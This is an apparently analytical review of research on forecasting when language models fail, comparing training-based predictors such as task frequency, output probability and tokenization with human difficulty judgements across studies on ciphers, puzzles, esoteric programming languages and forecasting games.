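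Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off and found that the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Individual models improved or worsened considerably. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a note written partway through helps only if the model can tell which item it refers to, which it can't do when the items are identical. Reasoning helped much more on tasks where the model could write down a current value and find its place again, such as tracking objects as they moved.

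Some of the errors resemble effects of output probability. When models were wrong by more than ten, their answers clustered on round numbers, which are also common in text. One model could count up to 89 items separated by commas, but only up to 19 separated by section signs (§). Commas are far more common, but the tokenizer may also treat the two signs differently. Dai and Fan did not measure frequency in training text, so these results are suggestive at best.

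### A second objective

Reinforcement learning gives a model a different goal from predicting text. In a common form, the model writes several chains of thought for a question, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm makes the successful chains more probable. The goal is to maximize the expected reward:

J = Σ P(chain, answer | question) × R(answer)

The sum runs over everything the model could write. R is the reward, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this kind of reward maximization as a likely reason for o1's improvement, though OpenAI has not published the details of the model's training.

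This reward does not depend on how probable the answer is as text. A correct decoding earns 1 whether it is "mariner" or "xcbrouw", so training on enough nonsense messages should teach a model to stop changing them into English. But developers have more reason to train on mathematics and programming than on decoding nonsense, and most improbable answers will never come up in training.

Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model and can reward only what that model writes. Suppose the model tries each question 16 times. With a 50% chance of success on each attempt, it will almost certainly find a right answer to learn from, but with a 1 in 1,000 chance, it will do so for only 1.6% of questions. Rare tasks could remain hard after reinforcement learning, even if right answers earn the same reward on every task, because the pretrained model may produce too few right answers to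 learn from. This suggests that the effects of pretraining should shrink most on tasks that developers include in later training and that the model can already sometimes solve.

Researchers disagree about how far such training generalizes. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy eventually collapsed to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves disks between pegs, but made a mistake within about five moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suggested that the model had seen few river-crossing puzzles of that size because they are rare on the web.

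Critics replied that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. They also pointed out that the full solution to a large Tower of Hanoi can exceed the output limit, since n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. Both criticisms weaken the claim that reasoning collapses on large puzzles, but neither explains the early mistakes in a small river-crossing puzzle that does have a solution. Those mistakes are still weak evidence for an effect of frequency, because the two puzzles differ in much more than how often people write about them. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved by repeating a simple procedure, whereas the river crossing requires a search for moves that break no rule.

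Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial letter tasks, so they knew what was in the training data. Chain of thought worked on problems like those in training but broke down when they changed the task, length or format. This is good evidence that chain of thought can depend on the training distribution, but small models trained on one narrow kind of problem have had little opportunity to learn anything more general.

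Results on deliberately unfamiliar tasks are evidence that large reasoning models do not consistently fail outside their training distribution. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score on its standard set-up rose from 0.50% at the release in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Models can now solve many problems of a kind on which they scored almost zero six months earlier. The test does not compare familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same game, so it does not show whether models perform better on common tasks than on rare ones.

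### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming allows such a comparison because the same problem can be posed in a common language and a rare one. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in several languages. Five of the languages are esoteric, invented as curiosities. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands, which move along a tape and change the numbers on it. The prompt included each language's documentation.

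The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the esoteric languages. This held for all five ways of prompting, including some that let the model see the errors and revise its program. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave the same problems in four of these languages to coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. The table compares the best result from the first study with the results of two agents from the second. The repository counts come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

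| Language | Public repositories | Best result without an agent | GPT-5.4 agent | GPT-5.4 mini agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 13.8% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 21.3% |

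Frequency correctly predicts that Python is easier than the other languages, but it is a poor predictor of how difficult the others are relative to each other. For the five esoteric languages, the Spearman correlation between repository counts and the best results without an agent is 0.1. Brainfuck is the most common of them, yet five of the six agents in the second study got their lowest or joint-lowest score on it. Its programs are long, and a small change can break them, so the difficulty of the language seems to outweigh its frequency. The gap between Python and the esoteric languages is also hard to interpret because, as Sharma and Chopra stress, the esoteric languages are awkward by design as well as rare.

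The strongest agents solved problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 mostly by writing Python programs that generated the required code. They then ran that code and corrected the generator when the code failed. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, which failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed all of them.

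When Sharma and colleagues banned agents from generating Brainfuck code with a program in another language, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the benefit came from access to a familiar language. An agent that can write such a generator turns a rare task into a common one, so the frequency of Brainfuck in the training data matters much less than the frequency of Python.

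Weaker agents had the same tools but benefited less. A written description of the strategy barely helped them. Ready-made Python components for building generators raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Forecasting errors on a rare task therefore requires knowing whether the system can run code and whether the model can use that ability well. Even GPT-4o could write correct programs for every cipher in Musawi and Lu's tests, but the answers it wrote alongside them, without running the code, were often wrong.

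### Could any result refute the account?

McCoy and colleagues explain o1's high accuracy by its training for reasoning, and its remaining sensitivity to probability by next-token prediction. This account can seem impossible to refute, because one can attribute successes to reasoning training and failures to next-token prediction. Before reporting their results, they say that reasoning training might have made o1 less sensitive to probability, but that the sensitivity might also have persisted because o1 probably learned from next-token prediction too.

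The objection is fair against the general approach. McCoy and colleagues say a complete analysis must consider every kind of training a model has had. A researcher who can add objectives after seeing the results will always find one that fits. Outsiders also don't know how much of each kind of training o1 received, so they could not have derived the size of the gap in advance.

The specific predictions are easier to refute. If o1 had decoded nonsense more accurately than English, neither objective would have explained it. Finding no difference on hard items would also be evidence against the claim that the effect persists, if researchers had specified beforehand which items were hard enough.

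Researchers could test the Bayesian explanation on a current reasoning model without code tools, using a test fixed in advance. They would use shift ciphers with texts long enough to bring the model's accuracy to between 50% and 90%, and match probable and improbable answers for length and number of tokens. If the explanation is right, the model should do worse on the improbable answers, and its wrong answers should usually be more probable as text than the correct ones. If its wrong answers were less probable than the correct ones about as often as they were more probable, the explanation would be wrong for that model, even if improbable answers were harder for some other reason.

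Comparing accuracy on shift ciphers of 12, 13 and 14 is a good test of whether task frequency matters. Decoding a letter takes at least 12 steps through the alphabet for shifts of 12 and 14, and 13 steps for a shift of 13, so random slips should make 13 slightly the hardest. Higher accuracy on 13, the common cipher, than on both 12 and 14 would therefore point to an effect of frequency. Finding no such advantage on a sufficiently hard test would show that being common no longer makes a cipher easier.

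To test the claim about a second objective, researchers need to control the training. They could use reinforcement learning to train an open model such as Olmo 3 on nonsense messages in some rare ciphers but not in others of equal difficulty. If the two-objective account is right, the gap in accuracy between English and nonsense should shrink most for the trained ciphers. If it shrank equally for all the ciphers, the model would have learned a general method, and knowing which tasks developers had rewarded would not help much in predicting its errors. If accuracy on the trained ciphers rose but the gap did not shrink, there would be little reason to think the reward had weakened the influence of probability.

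## Do predictions from training beat human expectations?

GPT-4 did much worse on a rare cipher than on a common one, but that doesn't show that a cipher's frequency predicts errors better than ordinary human judgement does. To find out, researchers would have to test both kinds of prediction on the same questions and the same model.

### What a fair comparison needs

"Human expectations" can mean how hard people find a problem or how well they expect the model to do on it. A fair test should include both. People's forecasts could predict the model's errors better than human difficulty does if people know something about AI systems, or worse if they misjudge what other people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux measured both on the same problems but didn't test predictors based on training. McCoy and colleagues did test such predictors, without testing people.

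Olmo 3 would be a practical choice of model because researchers can search its training data. They would decide how to select the questions before running the model, and include many kinds of task. They would run the model several times on each question, since a single answer is a noisy measure of the model's chance of success. One group of people would answer the questions, and another would forecast how the model would do. The researchers would also count how often the training text contains each task and fact, estimate the probability of each correct answer as text, and record how the tokenizer splits each question.

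Researchers should then use the same method to turn every predictor's raw values into probabilities. If they fitted document counts to some of the model's results but left people's forecasts unadjusted, people would lose points for overconfidence even if they ranked the questions better. Researchers should adjust both on one part of the results and score them on another. Ideally the second part would contain different tasks, because a predictor adjusted using results on similar questions can do well without capturing why the model fails.

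None of the studies described below meets all of these conditions, so the evidence on which kind of prediction is better is indirect.

### People's forecasts of GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which players estimate the probability that GPT-4, as first released, will answer a question correctly. The 28 questions include the capital of France, crossword clues and the best move in a chess position. The score for each question is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the player gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a player who always answers 50% scores 0.69.

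Players did badly by this measure. One of Carlini's results pages lists other players' average loss on each question, and it is worse than 0.69 for 26 of the 28. The exceptions are the questions about the capital of France and a calculus problem. The average loss over all the questions is about 1.40.

Overconfidence probably accounts for much of the players' poor average of 1.40, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A player who gives 99.9% to the wrong outcome scores 6.9. If every player had been that confident on every question, an average of 1.40 would mean that 80% of the forecasts had favoured the right outcome. The players were surely less extreme, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe them as only marginally better than guessing, but the average doesn't show that they usually leaned the wrong way.

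The questions may also have been unusually hard to forecast. Carlini invites readers to submit questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, and may have chosen the originals in the same way. People might do better on a random sample of the questions they ask models. The game included no training-based forecasts to compare with people's forecasts, and training-based forecasts might not have done well on questions like these.

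### Predictors trained on a model's results

A computer program can also learn to forecast a model's errors from its past results, but most of the programs Pacchiardi and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. They also measured how useful each program would be to someone who sets a limit on the error rate. This user rejects the questions the model is predicted to be least likely to answer correctly, until its error rate on the rest is within the limit. The share of questions that remain is called the predictably valid region. For the best pairs of model and program, this region was fairly large when the limit was 20%, but drastically smaller at 10%.

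In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) got much better forecasts by rating what each question demands. They wrote scales for 18 demands, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven of the demands are abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which is high when a question combines many small tasks, and atypicality, which is high when a question is unlike those likely to be in a model's training data. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked how well its ratings agreed with people's.

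The approach compares a question's demands with a model's abilities. On these scales, a model with an ability of 2 succeeds half the time on questions that demand level 2. It will probably fail a question that demands level 4, even if all its other abilities are strong. For the actual forecasts, the researchers trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on the 19 ratings and each model's results.

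They compared this predictor with two that used only the text of the questions. One was a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to predict success, and the other used word embeddings. The table gives the AUROC of each, averaged over 15 models and weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions used for scoring | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
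| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings predicted success no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but did better on new ones. They were also well calibrated on new benchmarks, where the predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

Part of the AUROC may come from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right on one task and 50% on another, and half the questions come from each. A predictor that uses only the task a question belongs to will have an AUROC of 0.78, although it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a task. This could help explain why the scores are so much higher than those of Pacchiardi and colleagues, who trained and tested their programs on a single set of exam questions.

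Forecasts for reasoning models also lost more accuracy on new benchmarks. The AUROC of the demand ratings fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of very hard questions. The full version of o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the best models still often succeeded at the highest level of demand.

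These results don't clearly favour either training-based predictions or human expectations. Most of the scales come from research on human abilities, and people wrote them, so the method is partly a more detailed form of human judgement, corrected by the model's own results. The results suggest that human ideas about difficulty are more useful when they aren't reduced to a single number. Atypicality is the rating closest to task frequency, but a language model estimates it without using corpus counts. The scores in the table combine all 19 ratings, so they don't show how much atypicality contributes.

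Another method makes its prediction after the model has produced an answer. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a copy of a reasoning model to read the original model's chain of thought and forecast how the original would behave if run again. One task was to predict how likely the original was to repeat its answer, which the researchers measured by running it ten times on each question.

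For Qwen3.5-2B, a small reasoning model, the trained forecaster's predictions of repeated answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the true values. Given the same chains of thought, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made predictions with correlations of only 0.22 and 0.27. The trained forecaster had evidently learned something from the chains that isn't apparent from reading them as ordinary text, so people may also be limited in what they can infer from them.

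These forecasts are about how consistently a model answers, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. They were also weak on unfamiliar question sets. When Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster for Olmo 3 on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, the correlation between predicted and actual consistency was only 0.01 to 0.24. Further training on the third set raised the correlation. Levy and colleagues chose Olmo 3 partly because its training data are public, so later researchers could test whether counts from those data improve the forecasts.

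### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

The best-known recent evidence for human difficulty as a predictor concerns effort. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) reports that reasoning models write longer chains of thought on problems that take people longer to solve, both within and between tasks. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) puts the correlation between 0.34 and 0.89 across seven tasks, including arithmetic and formal logic.

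Some of this could reflect the length of the question, since long questions take people longer to read and may also lead to longer chains of thought. A partial correlation removes the part of the relation that a third quantity can account for:

r(x,y given z) = [r(x,y) − r(x,z) r(y,z)] / √[(1 − r(x,z)²)(1 − r(y,z)²)]

Question length can inflate the correlation between people's response times and the number of tokens in a model's chain of thought. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which covers problems about finding the best explanation, reported a correlation of 0.669 between question length and response time. Suppose, hypothetically, that token count had a correlation of 0.7 with question length and 0.6 with response time. Controlling for length would then reduce the 0.6 to 0.25. The study did control for length, and the relation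 between response time and token count remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model.

Models' effort doesn't match people's on every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested people and models on invented strings that look like words. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on items that took people longer, but the study found no general match between the number of tokens models used and people's response times.

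Davidson tested a task with no correct answers. 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which one more clearly broke a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same offensive term, people could not decide by comparing the terms and took 31% longer. The models' chains of thought were between 51% and 306% longer. Davidson varied the difficulty himself, so he didn't have to infer it from how long people took.

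However, the correlation between a person's response time and a model's token count was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the results for each combination of offensive terms. Averaging removes the differences between individual people and posts, so human difficulty could be a good guide to which kinds of case need more work without being much help in predicting a particular one.

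Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that both people and models take longer on harder problems. On the same problem, however, models use more tokens when they get the answer wrong than when they get it right, while people spend less time when they get it wrong. A model that closely matches people in effort across problems may therefore not fail on the same ones.

Researchers also disagree about why a model's effort matches human difficulty. Davidson discusses the objection that models may have learned from demonstrations that were longer for harder problems. The match would then come from the training data, and human difficulty would predict a model's effort because people's writing reflects what they find hard. Davidson replies that reinforcement learning also affects the length of a chain of thought, and that memorized demonstrations are less likely to explain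 his results because his task was new and the posts were similar in length. He accepts that models may have learned to write more about ambiguous comparisons in general.

If reasoning effort caused the match, we might expect changing the amount of reasoning to change the match. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the effort setting of two GPT-OSS models did not change it, but the study covers only that family of models.

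Accuracy provides more direct evidence. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short two-choice questions about everyday situations. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", but people and models often chose "warmer". Both also did better on compass-direction questions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a nearby painting, though the choice of landmark doesn't affect the answer.

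People got 71% of the questions right. The model that matched them best, a small Google model called Gemma 4 12B, got 61% right. Across the study's 22 combinations of topic and question format, the correlation between people's accuracy and the model's preference for the right answer was 0.89.

Studdiford and Lupyan then controlled for how common the three-word sequences in each question were, and how predictable GPT-2 found the text. The relation between people's and models' results hardly changed, with the coefficient going from 0.027 to 0.026. This is good evidence that people and models share difficulties that common wording does not explain. But these controls are close to input probability, which McCoy and colleagues expected to be the weakest of their predictors. They don't measure how often text describes situations such as soup cooling on a table or someone turning away from a painting,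 so the shared difficulties could still come from how familiar each situation is.

What people found difficult also predicted the results of leading models less well than Gemma's. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above people. The weaker match may be partly because a model that makes few errors leaves less variation to predict.

### When frequency adds to human difficulty

People also reason better about familiar material. Studdiford and Lupyan cite older experiments in which people could apply a logical rule in one setting but not in another, and an experiment in which people who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes judged 798 to be odd. Rare tasks are also often hard for reasons unrelated to training, since people tend to avoid long and awkward procedures. Predictions based on frequency and on human difficulty will therefore often agree, so a study that tests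 only one of them can't show that it is the better predictor.

A more useful question may be whether task frequency improves a forecast that already accounts for how hard humans find the task. The table pairs the same ten invented questions, difficulties and model answers with two invented sets of task frequencies.

| Question | People who fail | Frequency, case A | Frequency, case B | Model's answer |
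|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | common | common | right |
| 2 | 10% | rare | common | right |
| 3 | 30% | common | common | right |
| 4 | 30% | rare | common | wrong |
| 5 | 50% | common | rare | right |
| 6 | 50% | rare | rare | wrong |
| 7 | 70% | common | rare | right |
| 8 | 70% | rare | rare | wrong |
| 9 | 90% | common | rare | wrong |
| 10 | 90% | rare | rare | wrong |

Human difficulty alone gives an AUROC of 0.82. In case A, frequency alone gives 0.80, and combining the two works better. If we add 50 points to the difficulty of each rare question, every right answer ranks ahead of every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1.

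In case B, frequency alone still gives an AUROC of 0.70, so a researcher who tested only frequency would find that it predicts errors. But the rare questions are exactly those that at least half of people fail, so you can already tell from a question's difficulty whether it is rare. Adding points to the rare questions therefore leaves the order unchanged, and the AUROC stays at 0.82.

Shift ciphers are probably more like case A, because a shift of 2 is no more complicated than a shift of 3. Questions about little-known cities, such as those in the *Nature* study, are probably more like case B. Even in case A, frequency doesn't affect the easiest or the hardest pair of questions.

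The perfect score in case A is misleading, because the 50 points were chosen to fit the answers. With real data, researchers could estimate the weights on one set of questions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (share of people who fail) + b₂ × log(frequency)

where p is the chance that the model answers correctly. They would then compare this formula with a version without the last term, using new questions. If the forecasts were no better with the term, frequency would add nothing useful, even if it correlated with the model's errors. The same comparison works in reverse, to see whether human difficulty adds anything to frequency.

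### Practical limits of each method

Predictors based on training data are limited when that data is secret, and some also require the correct answer, which a user usually doesn't have. Researchers can measure how hard questions are for humans without the training data, but they need answers from many people. Dreyfuss and Raux had to collect roughly 17,000. A user can guess how hard a question is without collecting any answers, but the guess may be wrong.

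Frequency also depends on what counts as the same task. Adding two numbers in base 9 could count as addition, which is very common in text, or as base 9 arithmetic, which is rare. A researcher would expect a model to succeed if the task counts as addition and to fail if it counts as base 9 arithmetic, so choosing the category after seeing the results can make either forecast look right. Measuring human difficulty leaves less room for this choice because people answer the question itself, but the result depends on who is tested, since a problem that most adults fail may be easy for engineers.

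Hindsight can also affect the choice of examples. Suppose that frequency and human difficulty each predict the model's result correctly on 70% of 1,000 questions, and that their mistakes are independent. Frequency will be right and human difficulty wrong on 210 questions, and the reverse will be true on another 210. An author could fill a paper with striking examples from the first group even though the two predictors are equally good. The ciphers and the strawberry question became well known because models failed on them. They are evidence that such errors exist, but not of how often frequency or tokenization gives the better forecast.

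More accurate models make every predictor harder to test. If a model gets 95% of questions right, researchers need about 2,000 questions to collect 100 errors. Human difficulty also can't distinguish between questions that nearly everyone fails. To address this, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose adding a second set of scales for questions now rated 5 or above. Frequency has no such upper limit, but the hardest questions may be so unusual that every count is close to zero.

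### Could people learn to forecast better?

If the training-based predictors work, people who know about them should make better forecasts. None of the forecasting studies above taught people about training data or tokens and then tested them on new questions. The closest evidence concerns experience and feedback in the form of a score, neither of which explains why a model fails. Experience made no difference in the experiment by He and colleagues, and feedback only partly corrected people's high opinion of AI partners in the experiment by Kelly and colleagues.

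The model's own explanations may not help much either. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and others in which people who read a model's explanation for a statement still could not reliably judge whether the statement was correct.

Researchers could test whether teaching improves people's forecasts by randomly assigning them to one of two short lessons of equal length. One would explain task frequency, output probability and tokenization, and the other would cover only how accurate language models are in general. Both groups would then forecast a model's answers to the same new questions.

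The second lesson is necessary because people may become more cautious when they hear that models make surprising mistakes, and caution alone can greatly improve a score. In Carlini's game, players would have cut their average loss from about 1.40 to 0.69 by forecasting 50% on every question, without knowing any more about which ones GPT-4 would get wrong. Researchers should therefore also compare the groups' AUROC, which improves only if people get better at ranking the questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly.

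A lesson could also make forecasts worse. Someone taught that models fail at rare tasks would have expected GPT-5.4 to struggle with the esoteric programming language Befunge-98, but it solved every problem when it could run code. Similarly, someone taught about tokens might expect a model to miscount letters even when it can write a program to count them. A good test would include questions like these and tell both groups which tools the model can use.
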